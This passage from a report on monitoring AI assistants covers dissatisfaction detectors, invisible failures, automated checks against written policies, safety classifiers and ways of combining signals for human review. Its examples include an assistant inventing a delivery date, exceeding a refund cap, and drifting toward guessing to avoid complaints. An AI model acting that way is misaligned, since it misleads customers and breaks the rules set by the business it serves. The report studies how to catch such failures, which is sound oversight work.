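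*TRACER* (2026) offers some support for taking the maximum. It presents a separate method that predicts agents' failures from signs of uncertainty in both sides' messages, and of the several ways it tested to combine these signals, taking the maximum worked best. The paper attributes this to conversations tending to break down at a few decisive moments, which averaging or adding would dilute. Removing the agent's side reduced the method's advantage over the strongest rival by about 85 percent. Removing the user's side reduced it by about 70 percent, so the user's messages contain useful information that the agent's do not.

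Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on 60 invented conversations with a dissatisfied user and 15 without one. It classified all 75 correctly. A model asked only whether the user was dissatisfied did too, so the test can't show whether the eight categories or the weights help. The test was probably too easy, because the invented users noticed the mistakes and often supplied the right answer. One, for example, told the agent that the finance chief had changed a threshold to $300,000. With only 15 satisfied users, a perfect result is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 18 percent.

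When a user corrects the agent, the system does more than flag the conversation. It works out what the user expected and what the agent said, then searches backwards through the trace for the step that introduced the difference. It identified the right step in 72.7 percent of the invented cases. Choosing a fix can require more information. If a user says that refunds are allowed for 30 days, not 14, the agent may have read an outdated document, or there may have been no document on the subject. The system chose correctly between updating a document and creating one only 33 percent of the time without opening the company's files, compared with 83 percent when it could read them.

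### When users label their own dissatisfaction

Most studies ask an outsider or a language model to guess how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages in its 107 English dialogues, 17.8 percent directly followed a marked reply and were counted as dissatisfied. Such a message may show no displeasure, so a detector that reads only the user messages can't be expected to find every case.

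The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is close to average precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each truly dissatisfied message when messages are ranked from most to least suspicious. If two of five messages are dissatisfied and they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which was 17.8 percent in the study.

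Some of the results, in percent:

| Method | Assistant's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | Previous and current user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on the labels | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| Outlier detector | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best score, 33.2 percent, is nearly twice what guessing would achieve. That could help a reviewer choose what to read, but about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong on average. BERT-small, a small language model, scored almost as well using only the assistant's reply as it did using the user's reaction. Adding the reaction to the reply raised its score by only one point.

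GPT-5.1 got worse at detecting dissatisfaction when it could see the reply the user was reacting to. Saito and colleagues give an example that may explain this. The assistant explained how to implement a search function, and the user's next message was a single line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 classified the message as dissatisfied only when the reply was included, perhaps because the user seemed to be ignoring the answer. Users may change the subject because they are dissatisfied or because they are ready for the next step. In the researchers' tests, adding the reply raised the outlier detector's score from 20.0 to 27.5 percent, so the reply did contain useful information, which GPT-5.1 seems to have misinterpreted.

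The outlier detector looks for messages unlike the rest. It did best when it also received the user's previous message, particularly if the current one was short or in a different style. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got a wordy one and replied "SHORTER". The user had marked the AI's response as dissatisfying, but "SHORTER" on its own is an ordinary editing request that many satisfied users also make.

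The same detector missed a user who asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". This user was also dissatisfied, but the two messages were too similar for the detector to find a change. A check for repetition might have flagged this user, but also satisfied users who just wanted more ideas. Saito and colleagues found that near-identical messages sometimes had opposite labels, so no rule based on wording alone could classify them all correctly.

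All these scores are uncertain. Each test set had only about 250 messages, about 44 of them from dissatisfied users. BERT-small's score from the reply alone varied by about seven points between random splits of the data. Messages from the same dialogue could also appear in both the training and test sets.

The pattern was different in other languages, though the sets were much smaller (20 dialogues in Polish, 26 in Japanese and 6 in Spanish). For Polish, the outlier detector scored 15.9 or 16.8 percent from the user's message alone, depending on the embeddings, barely above the base rate of 13.2 percent. One Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme in mind, but hadn't marked the reply as dissatisfying. These sets are too small to show that speakers of different languages complain differently, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume an English detector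 will work in another language. The phrase lists in the software based on Chen and colleagues' work are mainly English and, according to its documentation, miss nuance in other languages.

### Common feedback, uncertain meaning

In long conversations, reactions are so common that a flag triggered by any reaction would be nearly useless. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS, and labelled every user message after the first. Their categories were praise, which was rare, and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for something missing. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards.

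This doesn't mean that almost every answer was bad, because the negative categories include requests that could be a normal step in making a chart, such as asking the model to label an axis. People often don't know exactly what they want until they see a first attempt.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to find the feedback. On whole conversations it had 61.1 percent precision and 35.9 percent recall. The researchers had found feedback in more than 60 percent of the messages, so picking messages at random would have been about as precise. Recall rose to 69.2 percent on short excerpts that each ended in a message with feedback, so a detector that does well on such excerpts may do badly on a real log. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the task. Two of the researchers agreed only fairly well on whether a message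 contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70).

Praise can also be misleading. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random messages. The researchers read some of them and found users thanking the model for not refusing an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A shop that treated thanks as a sign of a good answer would miss a case where a customer was happy to receive a 60 dollar credit that broke the rules.

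Liu and colleagues tested whether the feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite replies that had drawn negative feedback, once with the user's feedback and once without it, and then trained two small models on the rewrites. Training on the rewrites that used the feedback raised scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions but lowered them in all four on longer, more realistic ones. A scoring model that did not see the feedback also undervalued the rewrites that used it. Knowing what a user objected to evidently helped with some answers, but applying that knowledge to other users' questions was harder.

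A complaint can also be mistaken. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected students' messages to ChatGPT, including "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The friend's mark is weak evidence that ChatGPT was wrong. Another student told the chatbot which answer to give if the same question came up again. Messages like these were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop using the chatbot, so they are worth reading even when the student is wrong. But a reviewer has to work out the right answer separately.

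### Failures that nobody mentions

A detector that relies on reactions misses any failure that the user doesn't mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how common such failures are. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, which recorded people's chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They left out immediate refusals and conversations that the collection's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each conversation. It found a failure in 62,557 of them, or 63 percent:

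| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but missed others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: the user gave no overt sign | 49,368 | 79% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a system looking for overt signs would catch only 12 percent of failures. Users also reacted in the mixed conversations, so based on the table, a perfect reaction detector would flag 21 percent. In those mixed conversations, though, it might draw the reviewer's attention to the less serious problem.

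The invisible failures fell into eight types. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the "confidence trap", a certain-sounding wrong answer that the user accepts. Repeated questions are typical of a rarer type, the "death spiral", in which the user keeps asking or correcting and the assistant keeps giving much the same answer.

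To see whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers had four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the original messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent with the older models to under 10 percent. Almost all the remaining failures were again invisible, and the three most common types were the same.

### How far to trust the 79 percent

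The length of the conversations explains much of the figure. In 63 percent of them (by coincidence, the same as the failure rate), the user sent only one message. That message came before the answer, so it can't contain a reaction to it, and any failure is invisible by definition. Among longer conversations that went wrong, the invisible share drops to 50 percent, so users reacted to something in about half of them.

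The same problem is worse in the rerun. Every conversation had one message, and no user saw the new answers, so almost no failure could have been visible. The rerun is better evidence that newer models fail less often, although Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with those of the other models.

The label "walkaway" is also hard to verify, because people stop writing when they are satisfied too. Deciding whether someone left with an unsolved problem requires judging the last answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models used to test the labelling method, read the full transcripts and gave the same verdict on walkaways in only 49 percent of cases.

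Potts and Sudhof dealt with such disagreements by changing what the models read. Three models first tagged features of each conversation from a list of 63, such as a factual error or a repeated request. The two annotating models then saw only a short report of those tags. Their agreement on whether a conversation had failed, and how visibly, depended on what they saw:

| What the two models read | Cohen's kappa | Same label |
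|---|---|---|
| Report of tags only | 0.84 | 94% |
| Report and transcript | 0.77 | 91% |
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 86% |

Potts and Sudhof chose the first method because it had the highest agreement. That agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because two readers of the same short summary have less to disagree about, and if a tag is wrong, both are likely to repeat the error. The tags were much less consistent than the final labels. The models agreed moderately on whether the assistant had made a factual error (a kappa of 0.49) and better on whether the user had corrected it (0.70). Even for strong models, it seems easier to recognise that a user objected than to tell whether the assistant was wrong.

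So a company shouldn't use the 79 percent as an estimate for its own service. The 50 percent for longer conversations is closer to what a support team would want to know, but it depends on the same labels and on models from 2023 and 2024. The broader finding is still plausible, and it fits the AT&T results, where the predictor missed most of the calls in which the system completed the wrong task.

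A user's silence may be more informative after a reworded request. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 multi-turn programming conversations. In 59 of them, users kept returning to the same starting point, for example to try a different wording. About 30 percent of these ended with two unsatisfactory answers in a row, and the researchers describe users who reworded a request, failed again and abruptly left. A system could flag a conversation only if the user rephrased a request and the conversation ended with no sign of success. However, a language model produced the satisfaction scores, and people checked a sample. In a separate test on 112 conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to rate users as more satisfied than human annotators did.

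### Who complains least

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof point out that many programmers are experts and that code is easy to check, so an error soon becomes obvious. Within programming, Zhang and colleagues' average satisfaction scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 2.69 for fixing configuration problems to 3.99 for questions about databases. As conversations got longer, more of the messages were about fixing bugs.

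The typical failure in creative writing and, to a lesser extent, interface design was the silent mismatch, where the response isn't what the user wanted but they don't say so. For example, someone who gets a competent poem in the wrong mood may use it anyway or write their own. Questions about facts were associated with the confidence trap, where the user doesn't object because they don't know the answer is wrong. A queue of complaints is therefore likely to miss people who would need an expert to spot the mistake, and they may be the ones who most need help.

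Relying on complaints distorts the review queue. Suppose a furniture shop's AI assistant gives 1,000 bad answers about assembly and 1,000 about how much weight a shelf can hold. Customers complain during the conversation about 400 of the assembly answers, because they quickly find out that a screw doesn't fit. They complain about only 50 of the weight answers, because the shelf is still in its box. A reviewer who reads the complaints would see eight times as many assembly problems and might conclude that the answers about weight are mostly fine.

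Relying on complaints can also penalise an assistant for admitting that it can't answer. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated ones, and least satisfied with refusals. If dissatisfied people complain more, a review queue built on complaints will contain too many refusals and too few hallucinated answers. A company that measured quality by the number of complaints could improve its score by making the assistant guess when it doesn't know.

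The desk customer could easily have thanked the assistant for the invented Thursday delivery date and left without complaining. They might have complained at once if the assistant had admitted that it couldn't reach the order database. Any complaint about the invented date would come on Friday, probably in a new conversation, and software that looks at one conversation at a time wouldn't connect the two.

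## Can breaches of a written policy be detected automatically?

Software has to compare the conversation with the written rule to find the 60 dollar credit that exceeded the shop's cap. For some rules this is almost as easy as searching for an error code, but others require interpreting a word like "advice".

### Whose rule was it, and who broke it?

The shop's assistant works under at least three sets of rules. The shop sets business rules, such as the cap on credits. The company that supplies the language model sets usage rules, which typically forbid things like help with violence. The law adds duties, for example on handling personal data. A mistake can involve more than one set. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. A classifier for violence and hate speech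 would not have flagged those offers. Software can only compare a conversation with the company's written version of its legal duties, not rule on the law itself.

It also matters who broke the rule. If a user asks for help with a weapon and the assistant refuses, the user may have broken the usage rules, but the assistant has done its job. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) judges the assistant's behaviour whenever the record contains any, and judges the user's request only when the record contains nothing else. It also separates attempts from completed acts. If a forbidden refund fails because the payment system is down, the assistant has broken a rule against attempting such refunds but not a rule against completing them.

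*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) records when each clause of a policy applies and sorts clauses by whether they permit something, prohibit it, require a step before it, disclose information, withhold it, or route the user elsewhere. Checking for breaches also requires a default for acts the policy doesn't mention. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to treat any act as a breach unless the policy states or necessarily implies it. Under that default, a shop's AI assistant that offers to leave a desk with a neighbour breaks a policy that doesn't mention neighbours. Under the opposite default it doesn't, so the shop has to choose a default before it counts breaches.

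### A rule about refunds and a rule about advice

Suppose the shop has the rule "Refunds over $500 need approval". Software can check it from the tool log without reading any of the conversation. If *r* is a refund that the assistant issued and *a* is an approval, the log shows a breach when

$$\exists\, r:\ \text{amount}(r) > 500 \ \wedge\ \neg\exists\, a:\ \big(\text{order}(a) = \text{order}(r) \wedge \text{time}(a) < \text{time}(r)\big)$$

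In words, a refund exceeds $500 and the log contains no earlier approval for the same order.

Writing the rule this way exposes gaps in its wording. Two refunds of $300 on one order would pass, although the shop may have meant the limit to apply to the total. An approval for $600 would also cover a refund of $900. The shop can decide once how to treat both cases and change the formula. A bigger problem is that the log may be incomplete. If a manager approves a refund by phone and nobody records it, the software will flag a proper refund. A customer's claim that the manager approved it can't replace the missing record. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks a customer-service agent's actions before they run, instructs its model to trust only values that tool results confirm.

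No log entry can settle whether the assistant obeyed "Do not give medical advice". Suppose a customer with a bad back asks which desk to buy, and consider four possible replies:

- "Take 400 milligrams of ibuprofen and rest for a week."
- "A standing desk will fix your slipped disc."
- "Many customers with sore backs choose an adjustable desk."
- "Ask your doctor before you change how you sit."

Almost everyone would call the ibuprofen reply medical advice, and most people would probably say the same of the promise about the slipped disc. The remark about other customers could be read as ordinary sales talk or as a health recommendation, so two careful reviewers could disagree about it without either misreading the rule.

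In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) score each answer from 1 (a severe breach) to 5 (full compliance). People scored answers under four policies, one of which limited medical guidance. Their average agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.630, where 1 is perfect agreement. A small filter trained for these policies agreed with people about as well, at 0.624. It would be hard to show that any detector does much better, because the people whose scores are used to judge it disagree this much.

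Clear breaches are easier to detect. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested an LLM judge on therapy chatbots, but the 116 dialogues contained no medical advice from the chatbots, so recall could not be calculated. The researchers then inserted one sentence of medical advice, such as a drug and its dose, into each of 30 dialogues. The judge detected these breaches reliably and raised no false alarms on the unmodified dialogues. This result is little evidence of how the judge would treat the remark about sore backs.

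### Required steps that never happened

Unlike a forbidden act, an omitted step leaves nothing in the trace, so software has to determine when the step was due and then search for anything that would count as doing it. *PolicyGuard* does this with a checklist. Its model has to assess every requirement that applies to an action, and a required step with no record counts as not met.

Some rules also specify the order of events. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark for checking insurance calls, marks separately whether one side provided the required information and whether the other had asked for it first. Information that a caller volunteers passes only the first check. If the conditions for a step never arose, the software records "not applicable". If the shop requires the assistant to confirm the address before changing a delivery, it needs the same label for conversations with no delivery change,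 which should count neither as breaches nor as successes.

Judges do much worse when the policy doesn't say exactly what the assistant should have included. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when a medical answer leaves out something the patient needs to stay safe. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, the judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, about chance level. On another 1,281 answers, which GPT-4.1 had graded against clinicians' criteria, the best AUROC was 0.66. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers in either set, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of that set. Most of the false alarms concerned gaps that weren't essential.

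The strongest judge was GPT-5 mini, so a current model may do better. Model-written checklists for each question didn't help. A shop would probably get more from a rule that specifies what to say, such as "tell anyone who buys a tall wardrobe to fix it to the wall", than from one that demands complete safety information.

### How SCOPE turns a policy into questions

*SCOPE* splits a policy into narrow questions, mostly yes-or-no, and joins the answers with ordinary program code. One of its test policies says that a support agent should pass the user to a human if the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and otherwise should not. (Here the repetition triggers a duty, whether or not it also shows dissatisfaction.) One version of the program works as follows:

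1. A small language model reads the whole conversation and answers whether any single unresolved request came up at least three times.
2. Code cuts out the agent's final reply.
3. The model reads only that reply and answers whether it connects the user with a human. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts, but giving out a phone number doesn't.
4. Code compares the answers. If they match, the agent followed the policy. A yes followed by a no is an omitted handover, and a no followed by a yes is an unnecessary one.

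The instructions for the first step count rewordings and failed fixes as repeats. They also require a separate count for each request, so two questions about a refund and one about a delivery don't add up to three. A reply from the agent doesn't by itself resolve a request. If a user asks again instead of answering a clarifying question, that counts as raising the request again.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program. It starts with a single question containing the entire policy and runs it on human-labelled examples. It traces each wrong verdict to a question or to the code, and rewrites that part. It then invents conversations where the program is likely to misapply the policy. A separate prompt labels each one using the full policy but not the intended label, and the conversation joins the training set only if the two labels match. This repeats for up to eight rounds, and the version that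 scores best on the original human-labelled examples becomes the final program.

For the handover policy, the researchers used 85 training conversations and 286 test conversations. In half of the test set the user had raised a request at least three times, and the agent had handled 139 of the 286 wrongly. The table shows accuracy in percent with three inexpensive models answering the questions:

| Method | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
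|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt | 56 | 66 | 69 |
| GEPA, which rewrites that prompt automatically | 61 | 65 | 86 |
| RLIE, which learns weighted rules from examples | 58 | 59 | 92 |
| AFlow, which searches for a sequence of model calls | 86 | 92 | 87 |
| *SCOPE* | 82 | 89 | 95 |

*SCOPE* did far better than a single prompt containing the whole policy, though AFlow did better than *SCOPE* with the two GPT models. Unlike the other methods, AFlow could let the model reason in its intermediate steps. The invented conversations improved accuracy on three other test policies but made no difference on this one.

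Strong reasoning models did better with the whole policy, with GPT-5.5 reaching 89 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 78 percent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model running the *SCOPE* program without reasoning, reached 91 percent at an estimated 1/46 of Gemini's cost. Verdicts from *SCOPE* programs also changed less from run to run. On another test policy, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37 percent of examples, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the two strongest cheap models using *SCOPE*.

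Because the agent had gone wrong in almost half of the test conversations, precision would be far lower in an ordinary log.

Even this fairly precise policy leaves room for dispute. In one of the invented conversations, a user asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. The user checks the tracking page, reports that somebody signed for the parcel, and asks again. After finding that nobody at the address has it, the user asks a third time. Under the official label, no handover to a human was due, because the second message turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery and so didn't count. An early version of the program counted that message and marked a handover as due. A support manager could easily agree with the program, since the customer had asked for the same refund three times. *SCOPE* can closely follow the labelling model's reading of a policy even when the company might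 read it differently.

### Models that read the policy, and classifiers that don't

Safety classifiers usually learn a fixed list of harms during training. Hoover and colleagues tested several on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations, each with its own policy of up to 91 rules, none of which appeared in the training data for their own model, DynaGuard-8B. The widely used LlamaGuard3 had an average F1 of 72.1 on six safety benchmarks but only 13.1 on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, which takes the policy as an input, scored 81.1 on the safety benchmarks and 73.1 on DynaBench.

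Feng and colleagues compared such models on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, which has 500 records that comply with a policy and 500 that break one. The false-positive rates here follow from their published scores, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | AdaptiveSafety: precision / recall / false positives | DynaBench: precision / recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (fixed harms) | 76 / 26 / 8 | 100 / 2 / 0 |
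| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 94 / 42 | 89 / 75 / 9 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 62 / 73 / 45 | 88 / 69 / 9 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 96 / 82 / 3 | 77 / 75 / 21 |

Qwen3Guard also received the policies, but it still used its own list of harms and missed almost every breach in DynaBench. Its precision was perfect, but it raised only six flags.

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each raised far fewer false alarms on the test set its own developers had built. AdaGuard's false-positive rate was 3 percent on AdaptiveSafety and 21 percent on DynaBench. If 2 percent of conversations were breaches, about a third of its flags would be correct at the lower rate, but only about 7 percent at the higher one. An organization can't tell from either test what rate its own rules would produce, so it needs to label some of its own conversations. DynaBench may also overstate every model's accuracy, because its developers tried to keep ambiguous cases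 out of the test set. Their human annotators agreed on all 25 test examples they checked.

Adding more policies makes the task harder. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger open model did so for 46.3 percent of texts, and GPT-5 with reasoning for 43.2 percent. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a model that reasons from the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who don't have enough examples to train a classifier for each risk.

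A trained classifier may suit a rule that rarely changes and has plenty of labelled examples, but it adapts less well to new rules. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), two safety classifiers had about 12 points lower recall on a clause they hadn't been trained on than on the clauses they had.

The wording of a policy greatly affects how accurately a model that reads it can detect breaches. A different system, also called *PolicyGuard* (2026), tries to stop coding agents from leaking confidential data. With its rules written out in full, it classified 96.8 percent of 927 prompts correctly and flagged 3.0 percent of the harmless ones. With a one-line instruction, its accuracy fell to 64.6 percent. It also flagged fewer of the harmless prompts, 1.6 percent, so the extra errors were missed breaches.

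### Flags on harmless text

A detector with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms. On general content safety, *Jev-Guard* (2026) classified 85.2 percent of examples correctly but flagged 54.3 percent of the safe ones. Its accuracy was still high because only about a quarter of the examples were safe. At that rate, it would flag more than half the conversations in a support log, where nearly all are harmless. On cybersecurity material, it flagged only 3.2 percent of safe examples but missed 21.2 percent of unsafe ones.

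Classifiers often react to a word or topic regardless of context. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports, from a sample of its classifier's mistakes, that the classifier sometimes flagged harmless questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. It also reports flags it considers defensible, on prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark had labelled safe, so some measured false alarms are disagreements about the label.

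Detectors differ in how often they flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested its detector on such prompts, such as ones that use "kill" to mean stopping a computer process. The detector flagged only 4.8 percent of them.

GPT-5.2's 42 percent rate on AdaptiveSafety has a different cause. Many AdaptiveSafety records are variants of one another, in which a changed permission or action determines whether there is a breach. Most conversations in an ordinary log are not close to a breach, so the rate on such a log would probably be lower.

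### What a policy flag should carry

A policy flag should quote the clause, point to the passage or tool call that may have broken it, and name the fact that would settle the matter:

| Clause | Passage | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits over 25 dollars need staff approval | The call that issued 60 dollars | An approval in the staff system, dated before the credit |
| Do not give medical advice | "Many customers with sore backs choose an adjustable desk" | Whether the shop counts general remarks about health as advice |
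| Pass the user to a human after three requests | The three messages about the blender | Whether a disputed delivery counts as a new problem |

For an omitted step, the flag should show the event that made the step necessary and list the places that the software searched.

Anyone with access to the staff system can check the credit flag with a lookup. The other two flags require someone to decide what the policy means. If a reviewer decides and nobody writes the decision into the policy, the next reviewer may decide the same case differently.

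The software can also cite the wrong clause. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a record broke the policy 76.1 percent of the time, but it identified the exact set of broken rules for only 52.7 percent of records. AdaGuard-8B scored 89.5 and 77.1 percent on the same two measures. A reviewer who finds that the quoted clause doesn't fit should therefore check the neighbouring clauses before dismissing the flag.

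## Do combined signals help reviewers find more problems?

The desk conversation would trigger several of the checks described so far, while one with a silent tool error might trigger none. A company that runs these checks needs to combine the results into a single reading list. Chen and colleagues tested whether a list built from signals helps people find traces worth reading.

### A test on 300 traces

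Their rule-based signals fall into three groups:

| Group | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Rewordings and corrections, near-identical replies, unusually long exchanges, requests for a human, thanks |
| Execution | Tool calls that produce nothing usable, repeated calls, cycles between tools |
| Environment | Rate limits, failed services, conversations too long for the model to read |

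The traces came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools serves a simulated airline or shop customer. Chen and colleagues drew 100 traces at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using a combined score of the interaction and execution signals. They left environment signals out of the score because an outage isn't evidence about the agent's decisions. In the desk conversation, the score would have counted the customer's repeated question but probably not the timeout.

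Three annotators read all 300 traces in shuffled order, without knowing how each had been chosen. They marked a trace as useful if it contained enough evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. A trace counted as useful if at least two of the three marked it that way.

| How the traces were chosen | Useful traces (95% margin) | Labels per useful trace | Failed tasks in the sample |
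|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 82% (73–89) | 1.22 | 52 |
| At least ten user messages | 74% (64–82) | 1.35 | 70 |
| At random | 54% (44–64) | 1.85 | 37 |

To collect 100 useful traces, annotators would have to read about 122 chosen by signals, 135 chosen by length or 185 chosen at random. Signals clearly beat random selection, but their lead over length was not statistically significant (p = 0.232). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 23 percent of experiments. Counting messages takes one line of code, so a company should check that its combined score works better than message count before relying on it.

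### Allowing for failed tasks

Failed tasks tend to give developers more to work with, and the length rule picked more of them. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at failed and successful tasks separately. With signals, 96.2 percent of the failed traces and 66.7 percent of the successful ones were useful. With length, the figures were 84.3 and 50.0 percent. They then calculated what each method would have scored with the random sample's mix of 37 percent failures and 63 percent successes:

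$$\text{signals: } 0.37 \times 96.2\% + 0.63 \times 66.7\% = 77.6\%$$

$$\text{length: } 0.37 \times 84.3\% + 0.63 \times 50.0\% = 62.7\%$$

This adjustment widens the gap from 8 points to 15. The adjusted gap is still very uncertain because it depends heavily on 48 successful traces in one sample and 30 in the other. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 30 points.

This adjustment suits a developer looking for less obvious faults, such as a policy breach in a task that the agent completed. But a reviewer looking for failed tasks would have found more in the length sample (70) than in the signals sample (52).

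The definition of "useful" also includes strong successes that a developer could learn from, so a useful trace isn't necessarily problematic. Of the 82 useful traces chosen by signals, though, annotators judged only 2 useful mainly because they were successes. The other 80 involved the agent's use of tools or its handling of the conversation. The study didn't measure how much these faults would have mattered to a customer.

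The annotators agreed only moderately on which traces were useful, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.477 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). A majority called 210 traces useful, and all three annotators called 130 of those useful.

More than half the random sample was useful, so even a perfect method could have found only 1.85 times as many useful conversations as random selection. Signals found 1.52 times as many. In the airline conversations, 86 to 96 percent of each method's selections were useful, which left little room for improvement. The methods differed more on the shop conversations, where 78 percent of selections were useful with signals, 66 percent with length and 35 percent with random selection. An ordinary log probably contains a smaller share of useful conversations, so a good method could save more reading there, but the signals would also flag more conversations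 that have no problems. Real customers may also complain and give up in ways that simulated ones don't.

Chen and colleagues did not test their signals one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining them. Combining signals also can't help reviewers find a fluent wrong answer that triggers none of them.

### Ways to combine signals

The simplest rule flags a conversation if any signal fires. Suppose a shop runs five checks, each of which catches 30 percent of bad conversations and wrongly fires on 3 percent of sound ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the combined recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* are

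$$R = 1-(1-0.30)^5 \approx 0.83 \qquad F = 1-(1-0.03)^5 \approx 0.14$$

With a base rate of 2 percent, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 30% | 3% | 17% |
| Any of the five | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| At least two of the five | 47% | 0.8% | 53% |

Real signals often fire together, so requiring two of them is less effective than it looks here. A slow order database can cause a timeout, a repeated lookup and an impatient second question, all in a conversation that ends with the right answer. Good conversations would then show two signals far more often than 0.8 percent of the time. Requiring two signals also misses every bad conversation that has only one, such as a conversation where the assistant invents a delivery date and the customer accepts it.

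*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an "any signal" rule, which flags a run if at least one warning fires. A system of three cooperating agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, while software checked for loops, failing tools, searches that found nothing new and other signs of trouble. A run counted as failed if it produced no usable final answer. Failure had a correlation of 0.55 with the "any signal" rule, 0.39 with the share of tool calls that returned errors, and 0.18 with the number of tool calls.

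Warnings appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs and 27 of the 98 usable ones, a recall of 84 percent and a false-positive rate of 28 percent. At these rates, if only 2 percent of runs failed, about 6 percent of warnings would be for runs that failed. The test also favours the warnings, because some runs failed by getting stuck in the same loops that the software was built to detect. A usable answer could still be wrong. GPT-4.1 mini compared 30 of the usable answers with the reference answers and accepted only 12.

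A weighted sum treats some signals as stronger evidence than others:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of signal *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Several weak signals can add up to a flag. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by using the highest weighted score instead of the sum. A company can set the weights by judgement or fit them to examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) fits the weights for hallucination detectors to answers already graded as sound or hallucinated, and can tune the threshold at the same time.

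A trained model can learn more complicated ways to combine signals. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared a weighted average with logistic regression and two decision-tree methods. The inputs were scores such as the agreement among ten resampled answers, the probabilities the language model gave its own words, and its stated confidence. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, each pairing one of four language models with a set of questions or coding tasks.

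Most of the gains were modest. On programming tasks, for example, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.84 to 0.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simpler methods often levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best compromise. Combinations trained on one set of questions and applied to another in the same field still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. The researchers did not test transfer between fields or between models.

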